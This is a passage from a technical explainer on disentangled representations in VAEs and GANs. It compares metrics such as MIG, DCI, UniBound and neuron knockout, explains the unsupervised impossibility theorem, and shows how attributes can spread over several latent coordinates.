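This rule is called exclusive-or. If we know only one coordinate's value, the face is equally likely to have glasses or not. Each coordinate alone therefore gives zero bits of information about glasses, while the two together give the full one bit. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) uses this rule as its example of synergy, information available only when we consider the variables together.

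If the code stores glasses only in this pair, any score that tests single coordinates will fail to detect them. Flipping coordinate 1 would add glasses to half the faces and remove them from the other half, so a search that averages the change over many faces would find no effect.

If we add a coordinate 0 that is 1 exactly when the face has glasses, MIG for glasses rises to 1, because coordinate 0 determines the factor and neither of the other two coordinates is informative by itself. But that pair still holds a second, complete record of the glasses. A decoder could use the pair instead of coordinate 0, so changing coordinate 0 might not change the picture. DCI's response depends on the probe. A lasso cannot use the pair, because no weighted sum of the two coordinates determines whether the face has glasses. A decision tree can, but the first split on the pair doesn't improve its predictions,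 so ordinary training may never make that split.

Tokui and Sato (2021), in *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, describe a version of the problem that needs no exclusive-or. Take a code with one clean coordinate per factor and append a rotated copy of the whole code. If there are many factors, each coordinate in the copy is a blend that reveals little about any one of them, so the usual scores stay high even though the copy contains everything. Their remedy, UniBound, compares a coordinate with all the others taken together:

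UniBound_k = max_i [I(z_i; y_k) − I(z_rest; y_k)]₊ / H(y_k),

where the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. For glasses with the extra coordinate 0, this is (1 − 1)/1 = 0, whereas MIG was 1.

We can find the kind of overlap from the same quantities by adding the information in the coordinate to the information in the rest and subtracting the information in the whole code. For coordinate 0 this gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so at least one bit is redundant, meaning the code holds it twice. For coordinate 1 in the code without coordinate 0 it gives 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, so at least one bit is synergistic. An exact split usually requires choosing a definition, and *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) counts at least 19 proposals with no consensus among them. UniBound is a lower bound that holds under any definition meeting a few basic conditions. When Tokui and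 Sato scored trained VAEs, UniBound sometimes disagreed with the older scores. Models with similar scores also differed in whether redundancy or synergy dominated.

WSEPIN, an earlier score by Do and Tran, needs no labelled factors. It measures how much information about the image each coordinate adds when all the others are known, and gives more weight to informative coordinates. In the example with three coordinates, any two determine the third, so none adds information and the score is 0.

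Mahon and colleagues used a more direct method called neuron knockout (NK). It trains a small neural network to predict a factor from the whole code, then trains another on the code without the factor's matched coordinate. The score is the drop in accuracy. If the code stores the factor only in that coordinate, the drop should be large. In the glasses example, removing coordinate 0 would not lower accuracy, because the network can learn the exclusive-or rule from the other two coordinates.

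### How trained models did

Mahon and colleagues scored five kinds of VAE, one in two versions, on dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D (photographs of a robot arm). The table shows two of the models. PartedVAE divides its code into parts, and the version shown had labels for some of the images. All figures are averages over the factors, in per cent or percentage points.

| Model and dataset | Matched coordinate only (SNC) | Whole code, linear probe | Whole code, neural network | Loss without matched coordinate (NK) |
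|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, dSprites | 25 | 46 | 89 | 40 |
| β-VAE, 3D Shapes | 20 | 79 | 100 | 8 |
| β-VAE, MPI3D | 33 | 51 | 91 | 20 |
| PartedVAE, dSprites | 19 | 26 | 49 | 15 |
| PartedVAE, 3D Shapes | 68 | 65 | 89 | 42 |
| PartedVAE, MPI3D | 24 | 43 | 61 | 3 |

On 3D Shapes, the β-VAE's code contained nearly all the information about the factors, but the matched coordinates alone gave an accuracy of only 20 per cent, and removing them from the code lowered accuracy by 8 points. An analyst who moved only those coordinates would be working with a small part of that information.

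Mahon and colleagues conclude that the models spread factors over many coordinates in nonlinear ways, but the linear probe results suggest that the degree of nonlinearity varies by dataset. On 3D Shapes, the linear probe raised the β-VAE's accuracy from 20 to 79 per cent, so a weighted sum of coordinates recovered much of what single coordinates lacked, and an analyst might reach it by moving along a direction. On dSprites, the linear probe reached only 46 per cent and the neural network 89, so much more of the information was encoded in a way that no single direction captures.

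They then tested whether the scores predict anything useful. In each trial they chose a combination of size and shape, removed every image with that combination from the training data, and trained both the model and a classifier on the rest. They then used the classifier to predict the size and shape in the removed images. This should be easy if a code keeps the two factors apart, because the training data still includes each size and each shape in other combinations. After correction for chance, no model got both factors right more than 1 per cent of the time on dSprites or 3 per cent on MPI3D. The best result on 3D Shapes was 30 per cent. When they split the images at random, the β-VAE scored between 89 and 100 per cent on the three datasets.

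The next table gives the correlation between each score and accuracy on the new combinations.

| Score | All three datasets | 3D Shapes only |
|---|---|---|
| SNC | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| NK | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| MIG | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Informativeness | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Disentanglement | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Completeness | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| SAP | 0.31 | 0.73 |

SNC came first in both columns, but the evidence for its lead is weak. The second column uses only six models, too few to separate 0.85 from 0.82. The first column has eighteen points, but accuracy was close to zero on two of the three datasets, so the correlation partly reflects how much easier 3D Shapes was. SNC and NK also had an advantage because they covered only size and shape, the two factors in the test, while the other scores covered every factor. When Mahon and colleagues multiplied the SAP scores for just those two factors, SAP's correlation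 over all three datasets doubled to 0.63.

### Removing the important coordinates

A similar removal test exposed a weakness in the importance matrix. In *An extension of disentanglement metrics and its application to voice* (Interspeech 2023), Zhang, Le Blouch and colleagues trained a β-TCVAE with eight coordinates on artificial vowels that varied in five factors: pitch, the rate at which pitch fades, and three formants, the resonant frequencies that distinguish one vowel from another. The matrix looked almost ideal for the formants. One coordinate had 99 per cent of the importance for the first formant, another had 100 per cent for the second, and a third had 98 per cent for the third. Traversals gave the same impression.

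Then they applied what they call latent decimation. For each factor, they removed the most important coordinate, retrained the probe on the rest, recomputed the importances, and repeated this until one coordinate was left. The formants should have become unpredictable after the first removal, but the probes could still predict them with reasonable accuracy. The order of importance also changed. For the first formant, the coordinate initially ranked second became the most important only after five removals.

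A probe that already uses one good coordinate gains little from a weaker copy, so the copy hardly appears in the importance matrix. Carbonneau and colleagues found an extreme case with exact copies, where the lasso gave perfect completeness whether each factor had two copies or four, because its penalty discards duplicates. A random forest gave 0.7 and 0.4, close to the formula's values of 0.67 and 0.33 when importance is split evenly over two or four of eight coordinates. With the lasso, pure noise also scored above 0.3 for both disentanglement and completeness, because the lasso still puts uneven weights on useless coordinates.

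Zhang and colleagues therefore fill the matrix with mutual information, a variant they call MIDCI. For the first formant, the leading coordinate's mutual information is now 79 per cent of the factor's entropy, and two others have 14 and 9 per cent. On average, the new ranking of coordinates was closer than the old one to the order in which decimation removed them. On image datasets, the older matrix sometimes did better for complicated factors such as rotation. MIDCI would still miss an exclusive-or pair, which decimation can detect if the probe is flexible enough.

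How much this matters depends on the analyst's goal. Someone who deletes a coordinate to remove a speaker's accent from a recording needs to know about every trace of the accent that remains. An analyst moving coordinates to see what changes needs to know which ones the decoder uses. In the vowel model, the traversals showed each formant responding to a single coordinate, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the decoder may ignore the leftover information.

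### How far the scores agree

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 14,000 VAEs, using six training methods and eight datasets. On dSprites and two of its variants, most of the scores ranked the models in a similar order, except Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score and, to some extent, a score based on interventions. On the other datasets, the scores agreed only mildly. Even scores that agree overall can rank a particular pair of models in opposite orders. For example, two models trained on 3D Shapes had similar traversals, with the second slightly cleaner if anything. The first had twice the MIG of the second (0.66 against 0.33) but lower disentanglement (0.77 against 0.94).

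To find the source of such conflicts, Locatello and colleagues separated the two steps that these scores share: filling a matrix that relates coordinates to factors, and reducing it to one number. When they used the same matrix for every score, MIG, SAP and completeness agreed closely with one another and less well with disentanglement. This supports their view that these three scores measure the same property. When they kept the formula but filled the matrix differently, the ranking of models generally changed. They recommend the DCI formulas with tree importances or mutual information, ideally both.

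The disagreement between scores matters when choosing a model. Locatello and colleagues used one score to choose a training method and its settings, trained again with a new random seed, and compared the result with a model picked at random. The chosen model did at least as well 82 per cent of the time when the two were compared on the same score, but only 62 per cent of the time when they were compared on a different score, using the same dataset. In a smaller test by Carbonneau and colleagues, with 36 settings of a β-VAE, some pairs of scores tended to rank the models in opposite orders.

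The scores also disagree in newer work. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, one VAE variant scores highest on DCI for 3D Shapes, but the β-VAE scores higher on MIG and SAP. Dapueto, Pastore and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled representations of microscopy images*, use OMES, a recent score that combines disentanglement and completeness in one number. Two of their models each scored 55 per cent on OMES, and 42 and 40 on MIG, but 62 and 44 on DCI, which they use to measure disentanglement. Carbonneau and colleagues advise against combining the properties and suggest reporting each one for each factor.

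Scores that use mutual information usually require the analyst to sort continuous values into bins. When Carbonneau and colleagues made the relation between coordinates and factors increasingly curved, most samples fell into the few middle bins and the scores dropped, even though each coordinate still determined its factor exactly. Yang and colleagues prevent this crowding by using bins that each hold the same number of samples. But in their robot model they score whole groups of coordinates, so even a perfect MIG would not tie a movement to a single coordinate.

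Code length can distort the disentanglement score as well as the completeness score. Joshi and colleagues mixed five independent factors linearly into codes of increasing length. Disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with one and a half times as many coordinates as factors to about 0.80 with ten times as many, although every code was a mixture. This is probably because a few of the many random mixtures lie close to a single factor, and the probe relies on those. A high disentanglement score is therefore weaker evidence when a code has hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Joshi and colleagues recommend comparing codes of equal length where possible, and publishing a random code's score next to the model's.

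## Why training does not line coordinates up with attributes by itself

Mixed coordinates and spread attributes have a common cause. Training rewards a generator for producing the right images in the right proportions, and it can do this equally well with many sets of coordinates. The generator would learn the set that matches the attributes only by chance, unless the model, the data or the training procedure favours that set.

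### Rotating the code

Suppose a face generator has two coordinates, z₁ for age and z₂ for hair length, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The density of a code (z₁, z₂) is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the code's distance from the origin, so a plot of many random codes is a round cloud that looks the same however we rotate it.

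Now build a second generator with coordinates w₁ and w₂. It first computes

z₁ = (w₁ − w₂)/√2, z₂ = (w₁ + w₂)/√2,

which turns the code by 45 degrees, and then passes the result to the first generator. If w₁ and w₂ are independent with variance 1, then z₁ and z₂ each have variance ½ + ½ = 1 and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0. The second generator therefore draws the same faces with the same frequencies. The face that had the code (1, 0) now has the code (0.71, −0.71), which is just as far from the origin and so just as probable.

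But w₁ and w₂ mix the two attributes just as the rotated code in the earlier example did, so disentanglement and completeness both fall from 1 to 0. The rotation doesn't require a larger network, because the first layer already computes weighted sums of the coordinates and can perform the rotation with different weights. A GAN's discriminator can't detect the rotation, because it receives only images.

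*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) proves that the same holds for the idealised training objective of a VAE when the prior is spherical. In its three-attribute example, one coordinate of the rotated code is 0.75 times the angle of the face plus 0.25 times skin brightness plus 0.61 times hair length. The new code reconstructs faces as well as the old one, but its coordinates no longer have individual meanings.

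### The impossibility theorem

If each coordinate is instead uniform between 0 and 1, the codes fill a square. Turning the square by 45 degrees does not give the same square, but we can warp it into a round cloud, rotate the cloud and warp it back into the same square. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) used this idea to prove a general theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

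The theorem covers any code of two or more independent coordinates whose distribution has a density. It states that infinitely many invertible functions leave the distribution unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. The proof constructs them in four steps:

1. Replace each coordinate by its cumulative probability, the chance that a random draw is no larger. The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
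2. Replace each of these by the value that has the same cumulative probability under a standard normal distribution. The code is now a round cloud.
3. Multiply the code by an orthogonal matrix A, which rotates or reflects it, choosing one with no zero entries. There are infinitely many such matrices, and none of them changes the cloud.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which restores the original distribution.

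Only step 3 mixes coordinates. By the chain rule, the derivative of new coordinate i with respect to old coordinate j is A_ij times nonzero factors, so almost everywhere each old coordinate affects all the new ones. For example, with two uniform coordinates and a 45-degree rotation, the code (0.84, 0.84) becomes (0.50, 0.92). Lowering the first old coordinate to 0.50 changes the new code to (0.24, 0.76), so both new coordinates move.

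A model whose code matches the true factors and one that uses the warped code produce the same distribution of images, so images alone provide no basis for choosing the first. Specialists in independent component analysis, the problem of recovering independent sources from a mixture, had known similar results for nonlinear mixtures since 1999.

The theorem covers arbitrary generators, so it does not rule out success on real data, which may have structure that training can use. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success requires assumptions about both the model and the data. The model assumptions make training settle on particular axes, and the data assumptions make those axes line up with the attributes.

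### An experiment with 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 VAEs to test how well existing methods work. They used six methods, each with six penalty strengths and fifty random seeds, on seven image datasets with known factors. Every model had ten coordinates and the same network design.

On average, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in the scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent. The remaining 41 per cent was due to the random seed, which determines things like the network's starting weights. No method was consistently best, and a good seed with a poor setting often beat a poor seed with a good setting. The exact percentages might differ with other penalty strengths, since the team fixed the six it used in advance.

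Good runs also could not be reliably identified without labels. Measures such as reconstruction error had no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. Settings that worked well on one dataset helped little on another. A model trained with them did at least as well as a randomly chosen one only 59 per cent of the time, even when the same score was used to choose the settings and test the model.

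Most of the methods penalise statistical dependence between coordinates. Stronger penalties generally reduced this dependence in codes drawn from the encoder's distribution. But researchers normally use the mean of that distribution as the code, and dependence between the coordinates of the mean generally rose. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, whose penalty applies to the means directly.

### How a VAE's encoder favours certain axes

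The VAEs in this experiment did better than the rotation argument would lead us to expect, because their encoders treat the axes differently from other directions. The encoder gives each coordinate its own spread and keeps the noise in different coordinates uncorrelated, so the cloud of plausible codes for an image can stretch along an axis but not diagonally. Designers adopted this factorised form mainly for convenience, which is why the title of the paper by Rolínek and colleagues includes the words "by accident".

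During training, noise in the code makes reconstructions worse. The model could reduce the noise, but the penalty for departing from the prior rises as the spreads shrink. Precision is therefore limited, and the best use of it is on the coordinates that change the picture most. Rolínek and colleagues illustrate this with a decoder that turns two coordinates into three values, which we can think of as pixels:

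4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y.

Noise in x with variance σ_x² contributes (4² + 3² + 5²)σ_x² = 50σ_x² to the squared error, and noise in y contributes 3σ_y². If the penalty fixes the product σ_xσ_y at 1, the smallest possible error is 2√(50 × 3) = 24.5. Rotating the code by 45 degrees changes the two multipliers to 30.5 and 22.5, which raises the smallest error to 2√(30.5 × 22.5) = 52.4. The rotated model can draw exactly the same pictures, but its smallest error from noise is more than twice as large, so training moves away from it.

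The best rotation makes the two coordinates' effects perpendicular, which means that if we multiply the changes they cause in each pixel and add up the products, the total is zero. In this example, this rotation lowers the error slightly further, to 23.2. In a real decoder, a coordinate's effect varies from code to code, so the theorem of Rolínek and colleagues applies only to small changes around each code.

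This mechanism favours completeness. If two coordinates each produce half of the same ageing effect, their effects are parallel, so a rotation can put the whole effect on one of them. The model can then fill the other with noise without making reconstruction worse, and VAEs do shut down some coordinates this way early in training.

The mechanism favours disentanglement only if the attributes have perpendicular effects of different sizes. If ageing and growing a beard change the same pixels in similar ways, the perpendicular axes will be blends of the two. If two attributes have perpendicular effects of the same size, every rotation of the pair keeps the effects perpendicular, so the mechanism still doesn't favour the rotation that lines up with the attributes.

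Two experiments tested the mechanism by replacing the factorised encoder with one that allows correlated noise. Rolínek and colleagues used a general normal distribution, while *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* used a more flexible distribution and kept everything else the same. MIG measures completeness, so the table covers both disentanglement and completeness.

| Experiment | Score | Factorised encoder | Unrestricted encoder |
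|---|---|---|---|
| Rolínek and colleagues, dSprites | MIG, adjusted for continuous factors | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, dSprites | Disentanglement | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| The same, dSprites | MIG | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| The same, 3D Shapes | Disentanglement | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| The same, 3D Shapes | MIG | 0.23 | 0.06 |

Without the factorised encoder, every score fell by about half or more, which is good evidence that the encoder matters. But most scores were low even with it, so it is far from sufficient.

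A rotation spoils both disentanglement and completeness, and in trained models the two also tend to hold or fail together. In their later study, Locatello and colleagues found that VAEs tended to have either one coordinate per factor or many factors mixed over many coordinates. The models less often spread a single factor over several coordinates of its own.

### Penalties on the code and on the generator

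Averaged over all images, the penalty that a β-VAE multiplies by β is the sum of two terms. One is the mutual information between the image and the code, and the other measures how far the overall distribution of codes is from the prior. A larger β therefore pushes the coordinates towards independence, but it also removes information about the image. Two other methods, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, add a penalty on the total correlation alone,

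KL(q(z) ‖ ∏_j q(z_j)),

where KL measures how much two distributions differ and q(z) is the distribution of all the codes. It is zero when the coordinates are independent.

Independence alone favours neither disentanglement nor completeness, because the rotated coordinates w₁ and w₂ are independent too. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* makes this point with normalising flows, generators built from invertible steps. Their ordinary training objective includes the same total-correlation term, but training does not disentangle their coordinates. All six methods in the large experiment had a factorised encoder and differed mainly in their penalties. This may partly explain why the choice of method mattered so little.

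A larger β can still help indirectly. Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, a paper revised in 2026, gives two conditions under which each coordinate controls an independent part of the image distribution:

1. Small changes to different coordinates alter the image in perpendicular directions.
2. The size of the change that one coordinate causes does not depend on the values of the others.

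The conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, and together they favour both properties. VAE training encourages these conditions only on average, and only in the region around each code that the encoder's noise covers. Allen argues that this is why results are so inconsistent, and that a larger β helps because it widens the region. In tests on dSprites, MIG broadly rose with β when the encoder was factorised but showed no clear trend otherwise. Lowering β from 1 to 0.001 during training gave both sharp images and good disentanglement.

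The best value of β also depends on the data. *L-VAE* reports that raising β from 1 to 2 improved disentanglement on dSprites and on a set of rendered rooms called Falcor3D, but made reconstructions worse. On MPI3D and Isaac3D, values below 1 tended to work better. The paper's method learns β during training along with the network's weights.

A GAN has no encoder, so researchers put the penalty on the generator. One such penalty targets Allen's first condition by discouraging overlap between the changes that different coordinates cause. It favours completeness, because two coordinates with the same effect overlap fully. It also favours disentanglement, with the same caveats as in a VAE.

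The Hessian penalty, which Peebles and colleagues introduced in 2020, is closer to the second condition. It penalises the mixed second derivatives ∂²G/∂z_i∂z_j of the generator G, which measure how much the effect of coordinate i depends on the value of coordinate j. If they are all zero, a traversal adds the same change to every face, so a coordinate that looks clean on one face is clean on the others. This helps disentanglement, but the penalty does not guarantee disentanglement or completeness. If the image is a linear function of the code, all the second derivatives are zero under every rotation, so the penalty does not favour any rotation over another.

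### Pairs, labels and changes over time

Information beyond single images can determine the axes more directly. Suppose two pictures of a face differ only in age. Their codes differ only in z₁ in the first generator above, but in both w₁ and w₂ in the rotated one. A training rule that lets only one coordinate change within such a pair therefore rules out the rotated generator. Nobody has to record the ages or say which attribute changed.

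Training on pairs that differ only in age favours completeness, because the rule lets only one coordinate change with age. Training on pairs that share an age and differ in everything else favours disentanglement, because the coordinates for age must stay constant while the other attributes vary.

Labels can supply the missing rotation. Eastwood and colleagues show that if a linear probe recovers the factors perfectly, the code matches them up to an invertible linear transformation. *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* uses labels to choose that transformation. It transforms the code so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, which leaves only a rotation or reflection undecided. It then picks whichever maximises the sum of the correlations between each coordinate and its label. The solution is a formula, so analysts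 can apply it to a model that is already trained, as the paper does with CLIP and other pretrained image models.

Aligning coordinates with labels favours both properties if the attributes are uncorrelated. If the attributes are correlated, the two goals conflict with each other and with independence. Suppose two attributes have a correlation of 0.6 and the code contains both exactly. By the paper's formulas, coordinates that are uncorrelated with each other reach a correlation of 0.95 with their own attributes but also have a correlation of 0.32 with the other one. Coordinates that are uncorrelated with the other attribute reach only 0.80 with their own.

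Researchers can also use labels to choose among models after training. Locatello and colleagues found that rankings based on 100 labelled images were less stable than those based on 10,000, though perhaps still useful.

Video can provide similar information without labels. Suppose that the angle of a head has variance 4 and the lighting has variance 1 in one scene, and that these variances are reversed in a second scene of equal length. Rotating the code by 45 degrees leaves its coordinates uncorrelated over the whole video, but gives them a covariance of −1.5 in one scene and +1.5 in the other. Requiring the coordinates to be independent within each scene therefore excludes the rotation and favours both disentanglement and completeness. Results of this kind belong to identifiability theory, which studies when any model that fits the data must recover the true factors. Proofs of this rely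 on certain assumptions and usually guarantee recovery only up to order and scale.

Another possible assumption is sparsity, meaning that each coordinate should affect as few pixels as possible. Glasses change the pixels around the eyes, and hair length changes those at the edge of the head. A rotated coordinate that mixes the two changes both regions, so assuming sparsity favours disentanglement. The assumption helps less with age, which affects the whole face.

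Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, prove identifiability from sparsity and several related conditions on how the factors act on the image. The proofs require no assumption about how the factors are distributed, so the factors can be correlated. However, they establish identifiability only for groups of coordinates. This gives disentanglement between groups but not completeness, since an attribute can still be spread over all the coordinates in its group.

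### Recovering the factors from images alone

A recent paper, *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, proves that perpendicular effects can identify the factors without labels or pairs, even if the factors are correlated. The result favours both disentanglement and completeness, because each recovered coordinate is a stretched or compressed version of one factor. The paper uses the position of a ball on a field to show why the proof needs a further assumption. We can describe the position by its distances along the two sides, or by its distance and angle from the centre. Both descriptions have perpendicular effects, so that condition alone does not decide between them.

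The paper therefore also requires that every combination of factor values be possible. On a rectangular field, every combination of the two side distances occurs, but the largest distances from the centre occur only at angles that point to the corners, so this requirement selects the side distances. A more technical condition rules out effects that appear only when several factors change together.

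The team trained 720 normalising flows on artificial data with three, six or nine factors, half of them with a penalty that favoured perpendicular effects. All the models fitted the data about equally well, but those without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors, while those with it often came close to perfect recovery. Correlated factors were about as easy to recover as independent ones. The artificial data was designed to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the experiment confirms that the penalty works under those assumptions but does not show that photographs satisfy them.

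The paper describes its result as a challenge to the view that disentanglement without supervision is impossible. The result does not contradict the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, because that theorem allows any generator. Restricting the generator is the kind of assumption they said was necessary.

Researchers also disagree about what the true factors are. For a VAE with a linear decoder and normally distributed data, Allen proves that the coordinates recover the perpendicular components of the data, provided their sizes differ. If the images came from two attributes with overlapping effects, those attributes could not be recovered from the image distribution. Allen does not count this as a failure, because the paper defines the factors as the perpendicular components. An analyst looking for nameable attributes would still find two coordinates that each mix the two attributes.

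*Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) relies on a different clue, sudden jumps in the density of the factors. A factor has such a jump if its values are common below some threshold and rare above it. In a plot of that factor against another, the jump lies along a line parallel to an axis, and a rotation would tilt the line. The paper's training criterion aligns the jumps in the learned code with the axes, which favours both disentanglement and completeness. The theory assumes that each factor's jumps stay at the same values whatever the other factors are, and it uses them as thresholds that divide the factor into ranges. A normally distributed factor has no jumps, so the criterion would have nothing to align.

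## Low completeness: one attribute spread over several coordinates

A rotated code both spreads and mixes attributes, but attributes can also spread for other reasons. In those cases, disentanglement can be perfect even though a search that checks one coordinate at a time underrates an attribute or misses it.

### Attributes that run in a circle

Suppose an encoder records an object's viewing angle θ as a single number f(θ) that changes smoothly as the object turns. To compare opposite views, take the difference

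g(θ) = f(θ) − f(θ + 180°).

After half a turn, g has the same size and the opposite sign, so it must pass through zero somewhere in between. At that angle, two opposite views get the same number. A single coordinate must therefore either fail to distinguish two opposite views or jump somewhere on the circle. Using the sine and cosine together avoids both problems.

Jumps cause large errors because neural networks compute continuous functions. In *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2018) show that every continuous code for three-dimensional rotations needs at least five numbers. In a simple autoencoder test, the usual codes of three or four numbers had mean errors 6 to 14 times as large as those of the continuous codes. At certain angles, the errors of the usual codes exceeded 170 degrees even after training had converged.

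Encoding the angle as a sine and cosine can mislead an analyst, though. Let s = sin θ and c = cos θ, and suppose the decoder takes the angle from the direction of the point (s, c). A teapot at 0° has s = 0 and c = 1. Sliding s alone from −1 to 1 turns it from −45° to 45°, a quarter turn. A teapot at 180° has c = −1, and the same slide turns it just as far in the opposite direction. At 90°, a small change in s does nothing. In general, a small change in s turns the teapot by cos θ times that change. This averages to zero over all views, so an analyst who averaged the turns over many images would conclude that s has no effect on the angle. A full turn requires moving s and c together around a circle, so no single straight direction in the latent space can produce it.

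The teapot models of Eastwood and Williams also spread the azimuth, or horizontal angle, over several coordinates. The table gives the azimuth's completeness and the effective number of coordinates that encode it, out of ten.

| Model | Lasso: completeness | Coordinates | Error | Forest: completeness | Coordinates | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.54 | 2.9 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 3.6 | 0.14 |
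| β-VAE | 0.14 | 7.2 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| InfoGAN | 0.42 | 3.8 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 2.6 | 0.25 |

The β-VAE's 0.14 is the most striking figure but the least reliable. Guessing the average would give an error of 1, so a lasso with an error of 0.80 barely predicts the angle, and its weights are weak evidence of which coordinates encode it. Linear probes are also poorly suited to measuring completeness for angles, because the result depends on where the scale starts. Given an exact sine and cosine in a ten-coordinate code, a linear probe uses only the sine if the scale starts at 0°, which gives a completeness of 1, but uses both equally if it starts at 45°, which lowers completeness to 0.70. The forest's figures are more reliable, and they indicate that the azimuth is spread over roughly three to five coordinates. InfoGAN's other four factors all scored above 0.9 with the forest.

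These models looked well disentangled by eye, but for each one, three of the traversals that Eastwood and Williams show rotate the teapot. An analyst who stopped at the first would think it alone controlled the viewing angle.

Two coordinates can encode the angle of one teapot, but rotation is harder to encode in a few coordinates when a model draws many shapes. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021), in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*, trained VAEs on handwritten digits rotated to ten evenly spaced angles. When the training set contained only 4s, a single coordinate mostly controlled the rotation, perhaps because ten separate angles do not form a continuous circle. When it contained all ten digits, rotating a digit changed many coordinates, and no single one mostly controlled the rotation. Principal component analysis showed that these changes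 were not confined to a few directions either.

Symmetry is part of the reason. An equilateral triangle looks the same after a turn of 120°. If we nick one corner, however slightly, the turned picture is almost identical to the original, but any coordinates reserved for the angle must differ by a third of a circle. A continuous encoder cannot keep them that far apart as the nick shrinks to nothing. Bouchacourt and colleagues prove a general version of this result that holds for any number of reserved coordinates. The theorem rules out perfect separation across all possible images, but a model might still come close on a particular dataset. To try this, they gave an autoencoder the angle of each turn and let the turn affect only two coordinates. On 2,000 simple shapes, it often replaced the shape with a stereotyped one. They acknowledge that a larger model with more training might succeed.

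### Attributes that cover several looks

Some attributes spread over several coordinates because one word covers several properties. Carbonneau and colleagues give voice and lighting as examples. A speaker's voice includes pitch, speech rate and other qualities that even speech experts cannot fully list. A light source has a position, direction, colour, shape, size and intensity. If each of these has its own coordinate, the code is ideal for an analyst looking for pitch or intensity, but "voice" and "lighting" have low completeness. In StyleGAN, a widely used face generator, several coordinates likewise control different aspects of hairstyle.

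Completeness therefore depends on how we divide the world into attributes. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* gives the example of a code that separates an object's position from its colour but mixes horizontal with vertical position. This code is disentangled if position counts as one attribute and entangled if it counts as two. Rotation in three dimensions cannot be divided in this way, because turns about the three axes do not form independent parts, so no code can disentangle them under the paper's definition.

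This kind of spread does less harm than the circular kind. Each coordinate still produces a change that a person can name, and the analyst can find each one separately. But comparing the sizes of their effects can mislead. If a classifier responds a little to each of six properties of the light, none of the six may stand out, even though lighting as a whole matters more than anything else.

### Spare coordinates

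A code with more coordinates than it needs can hold the same information several times. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, studied networks whose activity cannot be negative and whose training keeps both activity and weights small. They prove that, in certain linear networks, these constraints produce disentanglement. But the constraints do not produce completeness. Suppose a coordinate has activity z and contributes wz to the output through a weight w. We can replace it with four copies that each have activity z/2 and weight w/2:

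- The contribution to the output is 4 × (w/2)(z/2) = wz, as before.
- The sum of the squared activities is 4 × (z/2)² = z², also as before, and the same holds for the weights.

The training objective therefore does not favour one copy over four. Whittington and colleagues suggest that training may still tend towards fewer copies, because fewer weights then need to be aligned.

The noise in a VAE's code favours merging coordinates that are exact copies, but a VAE can still divide a factor's values between coordinates. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations*, call this factor disintegration. They trained VAEs on 3D Shapes with penalties that made the coordinates nearly independent. In one model, two coordinates controlled the object's colour, each over a different range of hues. Straight-line fits on these coordinates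 explained 23 and 17 per cent of the variance in hue. For the scene's orientation, the best coordinate explained 97 per cent and the next best almost nothing. The correlation between the two hue coordinates was 0.017, so a penalty on dependence could not have discouraged the split.

Cheng and colleagues treat hue as a scale from 0 to 1, but hue is usually measured around a colour wheel, with red at both ends of the scale. Hue may therefore be spread over two coordinates as much because it is circular as because the model has spare coordinates. Either way, an analyst who found only one of the two might conclude that the generator could produce only some of the colours.

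### How spreading hides an attribute

We can calculate how much a one-coordinate search loses. Let an attribute a depend equally on m independent coordinates, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1:

a = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)/√m.

Dividing by √m makes the variance of a equal to 1, like that of each coordinate, so a shift of 2 in a is two standard deviations, enough to take a face from average to clearly unusual. Moving one coordinate by 2 shifts a by only 2/√m, which is 0.5 when m = 16.

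When m = 16, moving all sixteen coordinates by 0.5 shifts a by 2 and leaves each coordinate at an ordinary value. Moving a single coordinate by 8 also shifts a by 2, but a normal variable lies that far from zero only about once in 800 trillion draws, so the generator has had no training on such codes and may not produce a recognisable face.

Now add a less important attribute b with a coordinate of its own, and a classifier whose score is

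a + 0.6b.

Across random faces, a accounts for 74 per cent of the variance in the score and b for 26 per cent. But raising b's coordinate by 1 raises the score by 0.6, while raising any one of a's sixteen coordinates by 1 raises it by 0.25, so a ranking of single coordinates puts b first. a's sixteen coordinates tie for second place, and each accounts for less than 5 per cent of the variance. The next table shows how this depends on m.

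| Coordinates sharing a | Change in score when one moves by 1 | Move needed in one coordinate to shift a by 2 | Move needed in all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 8.0 | 0.5 |
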